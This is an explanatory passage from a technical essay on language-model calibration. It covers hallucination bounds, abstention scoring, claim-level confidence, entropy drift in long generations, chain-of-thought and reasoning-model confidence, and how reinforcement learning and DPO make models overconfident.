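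$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times 0.1 - \frac{2}{364} \approx 0.195.$$

The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or just under 0.2.

Kalai and Vempala's original bound would be useless for birthdays. With 364 false dates for each true one, its term $3r/\epsilon$ is 0.82 at 99% confidence, far more than the 0.2 it would have to leave intact. The newer paper assumes that each person's birthday is random and independent of all the others. With $N$ training examples and a share $s$ of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, it shows that with at least 99% probability

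$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

For $s = 0.2$ and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 15% with 10 million examples and at least 19% with a billion. Here $s$ is a share of training examples, and the error rate applies when each question comes up as often as it does in that data. A chatbot asked mostly about celebrities would make fewer errors.

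The inequality also covers errors that more data wouldn't fix. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The correct completion of "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and for the same sentence about a man it is "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each, and its error rate on an even mixture of the two is at least 50%.

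### Would giving up calibration help?

Both bounds subtract a term for miscalibration, so they leave open whether a badly calibrated model could avoid errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study this in Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it writes a statement absent from its training data. Let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of unseen ones. Any given unseen statement is then true with probability at most $K/|U|$. They show that with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$,

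$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\epsilon\,|U|}\right).$$

If there are a million unseen statements for every true one and $\epsilon = 0.01$, at least 99.99% of the new statements a model writes are false.

Calibration doesn't appear in this bound. It matters only because a calibrated model must give some probability to true statements that aren't in its training text, so it will sometimes write new statements. In this framework, a badly calibrated model that writes just as many new statements will make just as many errors, and only a model that never writes anything new is safe from them.

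This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that correctly adds two numbers it has never seen together also innovates, but it isn't hallucinating. Das and Srivastava derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate from the share of missing facts. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound under the same assumptions, it doesn't weaken as the training set grows. But it divides that share by $K + 1$, so with a million true statements and 20% missing, the minimum rate it guarantees is at most one hallucination in five million outputs.

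One study tested the link between innovation and hallucination on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. When the models were trained on 2,350 short customer reviews, their innovation and hallucination rates were close. However, people and four language models judged only whether each new text could be a review, not whether it was true. The result is therefore weak evidence about factual errors in modern language models.

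### Uncertain models, definite sentences

The model in the birthday example is wrong about one question in five, but it is perfectly calibrated about truth. For 80 people, its semantic confidence is 100% and it is always right. For the other 20, its confidence in any date is 1/365, and that date is right about once in 365 times. The model's probabilities are enough to tell the two groups apart.

A single answer doesn't show which group a person is in, because "born on 4 March" reads the same whether the model gives that date a probability of 100% or 0.3%. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

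Training text encourages a base model to guess facts it doesn't know. People who don't know somebody's birthday seldom write about it, so statements about birthdays nearly always contain a date. Kalai and Vempala note that such text rarely ends with the writer admitting they don't know. A base model that predicts this text well will also supply a date, even when it has no information about which date is correct.

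### Answering "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model doesn't have to guess. Their counterexample is a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. But by their inequality, a model that makes no errors on facts it couldn't have learned must have a large $\delta$, so it can't be calibrated in their sense.

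Suppose the birthday model now answers "I don't know" for the 20 people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. Its error rate falls to zero. All of its output is now above the threshold of 1/364, but only 80% of the training text is, because that text gives real dates for those 20 people. So $\delta$ rises from 0 to 0.2, which is the share of questions the model answers with "I don't know".

The log loss on the true date also rises, from 5.9 nats (ln 365) when the model spreads all of its probability evenly over the dates to 10.5 nats (ln 36,500) when it spreads only the remaining 1% over them. Pretraining on this text would therefore push the model back towards guessing. If people regularly answered such questions with "I don't know", a calibrated model would too, but only as often as they did.

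The abstaining model is now worse at predicting text, but no worse at judging which answers are true. It still answers 80 questions with full confidence and gets them all right. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread here, because it refers to calibration to text, which a model can lose and still have accurate confidence in the answers it gives.

One can also leave the base model unchanged and add a separate program that samples 50 answers, returns the most common one if its share is large enough, and otherwise abstains. This would work perfectly in the birthday example, where the samples either all agree or are spread across the year. With real models, the samples only partly agree on many questions, so the program would also withhold some right answers.

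How large the share should be depends on the cost of an error. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target $t$ and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. A model with a probability $c$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$c - (1 - c)\frac{t}{1 - t},$$

which is positive exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the target and abstains otherwise, whatever the target is. One can check this from its answers alone, without asking for a probability. Most tests don't reward this behaviour. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining, so a model that always guessed would score at least as well as one that abstained when unsure.

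### Splitting a passage into claims

A biography or summary may contain dozens of claims, some of which may be false. If a biography contains 20 claims that each independently have a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 36% chance that all of them are true. A reader can't use a single confidence level for the whole biography to decide which claims to check.

Researchers therefore split passages into atomic claims, each stating a single fact that readers can understand and check by itself. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains two claims, one about her place of birth and one about the year. A language model usually does the splitting. Researchers then compare each claim with evidence, such as Wikipedia articles, and assign it a confidence. Calibration then has its usual meaning, applied to individual claims.

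Researchers can choose how much text each confidence covers. *LoVeC* (2025) attaches one to each sentence, because this avoids splitting the text into claims and is easier to read. But a sentence with two claims can be half true. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model list its claims and give a confidence for each. Both papers train models to state these confidences, so their results don't show how well calibrated a model is before that training.

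### How well calibrated are the claims?

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares several ways of assigning confidence to a claim. It tests seven post-trained models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families on biographies (Bios), questions on 38 topics (LongFact) and descriptions of things users asked chatbots about (WildHallu). GPT-4o split the models' responses into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google search results. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on two of the datasets.

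| Confidence in a claim | ECE, Bios | AUROC, Bios | ECE, LongFact | AUROC, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of other sampled passages that support it | 0.100 | 0.831 | 0.085 | 0.773 |
| The same share, ignoring passages that don't mention the matter | 0.374 | 0.642 | 0.126 | 0.585 |
| P(True), claim shown alone | 0.326 | 0.745 | 0.143 | 0.698 |
| P(True), claim shown in context | 0.355 | 0.745 | 0.119 | 0.744 |
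| Stated confidence from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.711 | 0.035 | 0.669 |

The share of supporting passages did best on biographies for all three smaller models, with an ECE of 0.10 to 0.14. This is several times the error that Nakkiran and colleagues found for short answers from the best-calibrated base models, though the models and tasks differ. Stated confidence had a very low ECE on LongFact but was fairly poor at separating true claims from false ones.

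Stated confidence was much better calibrated in larger models. On biographies, its ECE fell from 0.268 to 0.106 between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and from 0.415 to 0.114 between the smallest and largest Qwen models. The calibration of the other measure, the share of supporting passages, hardly improved with size. Combining the two measures for Llama 3 8B, with weights tuned on separate data, lowered the ECE on biographies to 0.041. So the models' outputs contain more information about which claims are true than either measure captures alone.

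Agreement between passages isn't quite the same as confidence in a claim. A model may put high probability on one school when asked where a scientist studied, and still leave the school out of most of the biographies it writes of her. In *Atomic Calibration*'s data, agreement was lowest in the middle of a passage, probably because models tend to open and close with general remarks, such as that the person is famous, and choose different details in between. This also limits how far the theory of semantic calibration can help. At best, it predicts that sampled biographies will mention a school as often as real biographies do, which is different from how likely it is that the scientist went there.

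Averaging confidence over a passage hides many errors in the confidence of single claims. If a model assigns 90% confidence to a false claim and 10% to a true one, its average confidence is 50%, and half of the claims are true. The passage looks perfectly calibrated although both confidences are badly wrong. For Mistral 7B's biographies, P(True) with context had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.248 on single claims but only 0.083 on whole passages. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* also finds lower error on whole passages than on single claims across its datasets and methods.

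### Errors in the grading

Claim-level results depend on the accuracy of the automatic fact-checker, and a small recent test suggests that it is often wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had DeepSeek Flash, a post-trained model, write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 of the 100 as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 labels by hand and found that 15 were wrong.

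After the corrections, the evidence supported 83 claims, contradicted 5 and was insufficient for 12. The model's average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, one of which it gave at least 90%. On the 88 claims with a clear verdict, it was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 91%, so it was slightly underconfident. With the original labels, its accuracy would have been at most 80%, and it would probably have looked overconfident. This example shows that grading errors alone can make a model look overconfident. However, five false claims are far too few to measure calibration properly, and nobody rechecked the claims that the fact-checker had accepted.

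Abbasli and colleagues also split answers into claims. They used post-trained models and adjusted the confidences on separate data. On TriviaQA, their method's ECE ranged from 0.006 for GPT-4o to 0.200 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's confidences were nearly perfectly calibrated, but their AUROC was only 0.623, so they would be of limited use for finding false claims. TriviaQA answers are also short, so this is a weak test of how the method works on long passages.

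### What about base models?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from post-trained models, so it doesn't show whether pretraining produces calibrated claims in long text. Liu and colleagues did test base models, including GPT-2 XL and several LLaMA and Llama 2 models, on biographies and encyclopedia-style descriptions. GPT-3.5 extracted each claim and found the words in the passage that expressed it. They measured the model's confidence in the claim as the geometric mean of those tokens' probabilities, and used GPT-4 to check the claim against Wikipedia.

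Larger models in the same family were better calibrated on short phrases, but not consistently on sentences or paragraphs. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, tended to be better calibrated than larger and more capable models from other families. Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA 13B fine-tuned on conversations, was worse calibrated than the original.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because the geometric mean isn't the probability that a claim is true. In "born in Warsaw", the earlier words may make "Warsaw" easy to predict, whether or not the claim is right. A better test would stop a base model just before it names the city and measure its semantic confidence in what comes next. Each claim would then become a short question like those on which base models are known to be calibrated, except that the model would have written the preceding text itself.

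## What happens when the model builds on its own earlier output?

During pretraining, the text before each prediction (the prefix) always comes from the training corpus. Suppose a web page says "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Warsaw". This raises the loss on that token, but the prefix for the next prediction still contains "Warsaw". When the model generates text by itself and samples "Paris", the corpus doesn't replace it with "Warsaw", so "Paris" stays in the prefix for every later prediction.

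*Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) distinguishes exposure bias from error propagation, though papers often mention them together. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, where a model learns from human prefixes, and generation, where it has to continue its own. Error propagation is the build-up of errors along the output, which this mismatch can cause.

### Multiplying probabilities

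The simplest argument against trusting long outputs is that the chances of error accumulate. If each of 20 independent steps is right 95% of the time, all 20 are right only about 36% of the time, as with a biography that makes 20 claims. A forecaster who multiplied the probabilities and reported a 36% chance that every step was right would still be perfectly calibrated, so the low success rate isn't miscalibration.

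The steps don't even have to be independent. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{step } t \text{ right} \mid \text{steps } 1, \dots, t-1 \text{ right}).$$

A language model conditions each token's probability on the earlier tokens, so the product of these probabilities is exactly the model's probability for the whole text. If every token probability were correct given its prefix, the product would be correct too, however long the text.

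Token probabilities are forecasts of wording, so their product doesn't give the probability that an answer is correct. Log loss also makes these probabilities accurate only on average, across prefixes written by humans.

Suppose a model writes out calculations one step at a time. Its next step is right 98% of the time after a correct prefix, but only 40% after a prefix that contains a mistake. In human text, 1% of prefixes contain a mistake, so the model's steps are right 97.4% of the time. If it doesn't recognise mistakes and gives every step a 97.4% chance of being right, it is calibrated on human text. But if 10% of its own prefixes contain a mistake, its steps are right only 92.2% of the time when it writes by itself, so it is overconfident by about five percentage points.

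A model that recognised slips could give 98% or 40% as appropriate and be calibrated on both kinds of text. But because slips are rare in human text, learning to recognise them would lower the loss by only 0.016 nats per step there, compared with 0.154 nats on the model's own text, about ten times as much. Pretraining therefore only weakly favours learning a distinction that matters a lot when the model writes by itself.

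### An early case in machine translation

Researchers first measured this effect on translation systems. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, trained a small transformer on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 1.39 percentage points when it predicted each token of a human translation from the tokens before it, and 15.83 points when it continued its own translation.

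Part of the difference may come from how the tokens were graded. On human prefixes, a token counted as correct if it matched the next token of the human translation. On the model's own prefixes, a program aligned the finished translation with the human one and marked as wrong the tokens an editor would have to change. The low figure on human prefixes is also uncertain, because *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that several translation systems had poorly calibrated token probabilities.

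Wang and colleagues found no increase in overconfidence towards the end of a sentence, though we would expect one if errors built up along the output. Single sentences may be too short to show the effect, but the result suggests that exposure bias doesn't always lead to error propagation.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, describe the practical impact of exposure bias as debated. In their experiments, it partly caused translations that had little to do with the source when the text came from a different field than the training data. A training method that avoids exposure bias reduced the problem.

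### Comparing entropy with log loss

An open-ended story has no reference translation to grade it against. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead compares a model's entropy with its log loss on human text. The entropy is the average log loss the model would have if text really followed its probabilities, so the two should match if the model is accurate.

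The table shows how the comparison works for a single yes-or-no event with a true probability of 0.7.

| Forecast | Entropy of the forecast (nats) | Actual log loss (nats) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | Entropy matches loss |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.632 | Underconfident |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | Entropy matches loss |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.765 | Overconfident |

The forecast of 0.5 also passes, although it is wrong, so this is a weak test.

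For text, let $\hat{p}$ be the model, $Y$ a human text and $\hat{Y}$ a text the model generates at temperature 1. The entropy and log loss at step $t$ are

$$H_t = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log \hat{p}(\hat{Y}_t \mid \hat{Y}_{<t})\bigr], \qquad \mathcal{L}_t = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log \hat{p}(Y_t \mid Y_{<t})\bigr].$$

A model is entropy-calibrated if its total entropy over a whole text it generates equals, on average, its total log loss over a whole text written by people. Too much entropy tends to make generated text incoherent, and too little makes it repetitive.

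Braverman and colleagues compared log loss on human text with the entropy of the model's own generations for four language models of the time. They reported both as perplexity, the exponential of the per-token value, which can be thought of as the number of plausible next words. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text but 61.2 on its own long generations, a difference of 0.95 nats per token. The other three models also had higher perplexity on their own text, though for one it rose only from 28.1 to 34.7. Entropy was close to the log loss at the start of a generation and rose from there. This suggests that the change of prefix is the cause, since a model with bad next-token probabilities in general would show a gap from the start.

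### Why low log loss doesn't prevent drift

They also prove a bound on how far entropy and log loss can differ. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's excess loss per token, so that its KL divergence from human text is $T\varepsilon$ over a text of length $T$. Pinsker's inequality implies that if some property of a text never exceeds $B$, its averages over human and generated texts differ by at most $B\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

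The property here is the negative log probability of the text under the model. Its average over human texts is the total log loss, and its average over the model's own texts is the total entropy. To keep it bounded, the proof mixes a tiny share of uniformly random text into the model, which raises the divergence to at most $(T+1)\varepsilon$. With a vocabulary of $M$ tokens, and after division by $T$, the result is

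$$|\text{log loss per token} - \text{entropy per token}| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right).$$

The bound grows roughly as the square root of the length. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) restate it for single steps in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. At step $t$, the entropy can deviate from the log loss by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$, ignoring constants.

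This bound allows a lot of drift. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens and an excess loss of only 0.0001 nats per token, it is 4.8 nats per token, more than GPT-2's entire loss of 3.2 nats on human text. It describes the worst case, so real models may drift less, but a very low log loss doesn't guarantee that they won't drift.

Log loss on human text barely penalises a model for giving a little probability to nonsense. If a model has a 0.1% chance at every token of lapsing into gibberish for the rest of the text, its loss on human text is only 0.001 nats per token higher than it would otherwise be. But after 1,000 tokens, 63% of the texts it generates have turned into gibberish.

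### Do larger models drift less?

Cao and colleagues measured entropy calibration in four families of base models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia) with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories written for an online forum, and solutions to programming problems. Each prompt included the first 128 tokens of the human text. For each model and dataset, the researchers used 5,000 examples and generated up to 1,024 tokens for each example.

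As the text went on, the log loss on human text stayed roughly constant or fell slightly, but the entropy of the generated text rose in every model family, as it had for GPT-2. The entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for articles and stories, but more slowly in large models for code.

They summarised the effect of size with a scaling exponent $b$, where the gap between entropy and log loss is proportional to (model size)$^b$. Across all families, $b$ was about −0.05 for articles and stories and about −0.3 for code. A tenfold increase in size would therefore reduce the gap by about 11% for articles and stories and by about half for code. The newer families did better than the older ones.

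| Model families | Exponent, articles and stories | Change in gap for a model ten times larger | Exponent, code | Change in gap for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Llama 2 | about 0 | about 0 | about −0.2 | 37% lower |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | 26% lower | about −0.35 | 55% lower |

Cao and colleagues speculate that newer developers finish pretraining on cleaner and less varied text. They can't check this, because only Pythia's developers have published their training details. Whatever the cause, the difference between families means the near-zero exponent isn't a fixed property of language models.

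### Rare tokens as an explanation

One proposed explanation for slow progress is that models derail when they produce something they saw only once in training. In a simplified setting, a model counts $m$ training tokens drawn independently from a power law, where the $i$-th most common token has probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. It then generates text by drawing tokens from its training data. Once the text contains a token that appeared only once in training, the model switches permanently to a high-entropy distribution.

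The chance of derailing at each step is the number of tokens seen exactly once divided by $m$. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Kalai and Vempala used to bound hallucinations. For a power law it shrinks in proportion to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1.5, a thousand times more data cuts the chance of derailing to a tenth. If $\alpha$ is 1.1, the same increase only cuts it to about half, because a larger training set also contains more new rare tokens.

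Cao and colleagues used the token frequencies in their datasets to estimate $\alpha$ as 0.918 for Wikipedia, 1.114 for the stories and 1.5 for code. These values give predicted exponents of 0.089, −0.10 and −0.33, which are fairly close to the measured ones.

Three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation, as the paper acknowledges. The two text datasets have similar values of $\alpha$, so the comparison is mainly between text and code, which differ in many other ways. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, but a power law with $\alpha$ below 1 can't be a probability distribution over infinitely many words, so the prediction for Wikipedia isn't strictly valid. Real models also don't go permanently off track after every rare word. The argument has to apply to rare ideas and situations as well, and nobody has measured how often those appear only once in a model's training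 data.

### The price of cutting off unlikely tokens

Developers keep long outputs coherent by suppressing unlikely tokens. They lower the temperature, sample only from the few most likely tokens (top-k sampling), or sample only from the smallest set of tokens that together have, say, 90% of the probability (top-p sampling). This makes the chain of errors less likely to start, but it also makes the altered model worse at predicting human text, because people sometimes use unlikely words.

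Cao and colleagues measured the trade-off by lowering the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8. Entropy fell and log loss rose. The two matched at similar temperatures for models of different sizes, which fits the finding that these models drift at similar rates. Instruction tuning had an effect similar to lowering the temperature, and the largest models ended up with too little entropy.

The trade-off is avoidable in principle. Braverman and colleagues consider raising the model's probability for every complete text to the power $1 + \alpha$ (a different $\alpha$ from the one in the power law) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. They show that the value of $\alpha$ with the lowest log loss makes the model entropy-calibrated. A model's entropy matches its log loss if and only if no change of this kind would lower the loss.

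This has the same form as the argument for semantic calibration. Base models fail the test, so an adjustment with a single parameter would lower their loss on human text, and pretraining hasn't found it. The likely reason is that the adjustment is easy to write down for complete texts but hard to make one token at a time. Cao and colleagues derive an approximate version in which the model's probability for a candidate token $y_t$ becomes proportional to

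$$\exp\bigl\{(1 + \alpha_t)\log \hat{p}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \alpha_t\, H(\text{rest of the text} \mid y_{\le t})\bigr\}.$$

When $\alpha_t$ is positive, the adjustment lowers the probability of tokens that would make the rest of the text unpredictable. Applying it requires estimating how unpredictable the rest would be after each candidate token. Cao and colleagues prove that, with accurate enough estimates, the adjustment calibrates the entropy without raising the log loss. Their procedure is impractical because it fits a separate predictor for each candidate token at each position, or 50 million predictors for a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

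None of these measurements depends on whether the text is true. A model's entropy could stay stable while it writes a long, fluent biography full of false claims. To find out how the model's own text affects its confidence in an answer, we need tasks where a long text ends in an answer we can check.

### Reasoning before the answer

Solving mathematics problems is such a task. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested chain-of-thought as their third answer style, on GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2. They grouped the sampled responses by final answer and ignored the reasoning.

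Base models that were well calibrated when they answered these problems directly became poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. The questions were the same, so the difficulty of the mathematics can't explain the change.

Their theory had predicted that calibration might fail here, because a model that reasons can't estimate how likely it is to reach a given answer before it has done the reasoning. If it could estimate the distribution of its final answers from the question alone, it would have much less need to reason.

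The models were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at each problem, and its errors are scattered over many wrong answers. The right answer is then the most common one for every problem, so the accuracy is 100% and the semantic confidence is 60%.

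The 60% is still the correct probability that a single attempt will succeed. It is too low only as a probability that the most common answer is right, so a user who takes a vote over 50 runs should be more than 60% confident in the winning answer.

The theory doesn't predict the direction of the error, but compounding is a plausible explanation. If a solution has 100 tokens, and each has a 0.5% chance of introducing a slip that the model never corrects, about 61% of attempts reach the right answer. Different slips lead to different wrong answers, so the correct answer still wins the vote. Cao and colleagues also found too much randomness in long outputs from base models. Nobody has tested directly whether the two findings have the same cause.

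Correcting the underconfidence by raising the right answer's probability from 60% to nearly 100% would lower the log loss by up to $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$ nats per problem, over twenty times the saving in the earlier example of a model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy. A worked solution spreads this over many more tokens, so the saving per token is still small. But the large total suggests that the error persists mainly because it is hard to correct.

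### Predicting where calibration will fail

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause more directly by measuring how easily a model can learn to predict its own final answers. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. The training data paired each GSM8K question with the original model's 50 final answers to it. For chain-of-thought responses, the fine-tuned model had to predict, without reasoning first, the answers that the original model reached by reasoning.

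The score was the fine-tuned model's log loss on 2,000 questions held out from training, minus the lowest loss anyone could achieve:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_{\phi}(B(z) \mid x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\pi_x)\bigr].$$

Here $p_{\phi}$ is the fine-tuned model, $B(z)$ is the final answer in a response $z$ from the original model, and $H(\pi_x)$ is the semantic entropy of the original model's answers to question $x$. A gap of zero would mean that the fine-tuned model predicts the original model's answers as well as possible.

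They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models, from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, in all three answer styles. Settings with a small gap also had small calibration errors. Both were large in all the chain-of-thought settings and in the exception among direct answers, the smallest model answering in full sentences.

The smallest model is the most informative case because it was miscalibrated even without reasoning, and the gap detected that too. With only the chain-of-thought results, the correlation could come from anything that distinguishes long reasoning from direct answers, such as the extra randomness of long outputs. The smallest model is still only one point among fifteen, all from one model family and one dataset. The probe would be more convincing if it also distinguished easy from hard questions within one answer style, or worked on reasoning about subjects other than mathematics.

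### Asking for a number after the reasoning

Semantic confidence comes from comparing many responses. One can also ask a model to state its confidence at the end of a single response, when its reasoning is already part of the prefix. This matters most for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of trivia-style questions and four of harder multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model had to work out an answer, think about how confident it was, and choose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning models had a better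 ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

The table shows three of the pairs on TriviaQA and on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions that each have only one reasonable interpretation.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Accuracy, NonambigQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 chat | 72% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 52% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
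| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 73% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 chat | 81% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5 chat | 72% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE Deep (reasoning) | 69% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts but better calibrated, so the improvement in calibration doesn't come from knowing more answers. The chat models mostly stated the same high confidence whatever the question. The Qwen chat model chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of the TriviaQA questions.

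In the three exceptions, a chat model had the better AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the format. The chat models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the closest one. Both numbers were too high, but the difference between them separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

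### What the reasoning contributes

To find out when the confidence improves, Yoon and colleagues cut off each chain of thought at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and made the model answer at each point. They used the two trivia-style datasets, where accuracy hardly changes with more reasoning. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the chain got longer. The chat models showed no consistent improvement, and some got worse.

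In one example, the model's answer was the Athenian reformer Cleisthenes throughout, but its confidence in that answer changed. Confidence rose when the model recalled another fact that fitted, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again after it ruled him out.

They then edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen and had the model state its confidence again:

- Without the passages in which it considered alternatives or went back on a step, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about as high as with no reasoning at all (0.150).
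- Without hedging phrases such as "maybe", the ECE rose to 0.109, but the AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. The model mostly stated either 95% or 65%, and the two levels separated right from wrong answers well.
- Without the part where it thought explicitly about its confidence, the ECE rose only to 0.063.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that considering alternatives matters most. The edit may exaggerate its importance, because it left only the passages that supported the final answer, and anyone who read such a one-sided text might become overconfident. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers gave chat models three examples of this exploratory style of reasoning. Calibration improved on both trivia-style sets for all three models they tried. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA.

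Exploring alternatives resembles drawing several samples and comparing them, which may explain these results. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improved when the prompt included five sampled answers before the question about one of them. A long chain of thought can provide similar information within a single response. If the model tries several routes and they all lead to the same answer, that agreement is in the prefix when it states its confidence.

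### Better and worse at the same time

Reasoning thus worsened the calibration of base models' semantic confidence and improved that of post-trained models' stated confidence. The two studies used different models, mostly different questions and different ways of generating text, since Yoon and colleagues mainly chose the most likely token at each step instead of sampling. But both effects could still occur together in one model on the same set of problems.

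Suppose again that a model solves each problem in 60% of its attempts and that the right answer always wins the vote. At the end of each attempt, the model checks its work and states a confidence. In 100 attempts, it states 90% confidence on 60, of which 54 are right, and 15% on the other 40, of which 6 are right. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated and separates good attempts from bad ones. Its semantic confidence in the winning answer is still 60%, even though that answer is always right.

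To have calibrated semantic confidence, the model must control how often it will reach each answer before it starts working on the question, whereas to state a good confidence it only has to judge one finished attempt already in its prefix. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude stated confidence from their theory of semantic calibration. They list Yoon and colleagues and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), another paper on whether reasoning models can assess their own uncertainty, among the studies that together leave it unclear whether language models are calibrated about meaning without special training.

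The reasoning models were still overconfident on harder questions. They rarely stated a confidence below 55%, which leaves a large calibration error on a set like NonambigQA, where they are wrong about half the time. Yoon and colleagues also made a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to the end of a finished chain of thought, but its calibration didn't necessarily improve.

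## What does post-training do to calibration?

The argument that base models are calibrated depends on log loss, which rises when a model gives an answer too much probability. Much of post-training uses a different objective. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and makes the one raters preferred more likely relative to the other. Neither method requires the model's probabilities to match how often its answers are right.

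Suppose that on a certain kind of question one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. If the model gives the first answer with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

Log loss would be lowest at the calibrated value of $q = 0.6$, but the expected reward is 0.52 there and 0.6 at $q = 1$, so a model that maximises reward always gives the first answer. All of its samples then agree, so its semantic confidence is 100% on questions where it is right 60% of the time.

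Developers usually restrain this tendency with a penalty, which is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the new model from the one that training started with. The penalty keeps the model from putting all its probability on one answer, but it doesn't restore calibration. Take an idealised case in which the starting model gives the first of two answers a calibrated probability $p$, and raters always prefer the right answer. A reward model fitted to their choices, with no more information than the language model has, will score the first answer higher than the second by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Maximising this reward minus the penalty gives

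$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 2/3$, a probability of 60% becomes 73%, and 90% becomes 99.6%. With $\beta = 0.1$, 60% becomes 98.9%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that needs no separate reward model, has the same optimum. Its loss is a log loss on predictions of which answer a rater will prefer, not on predictions of text.

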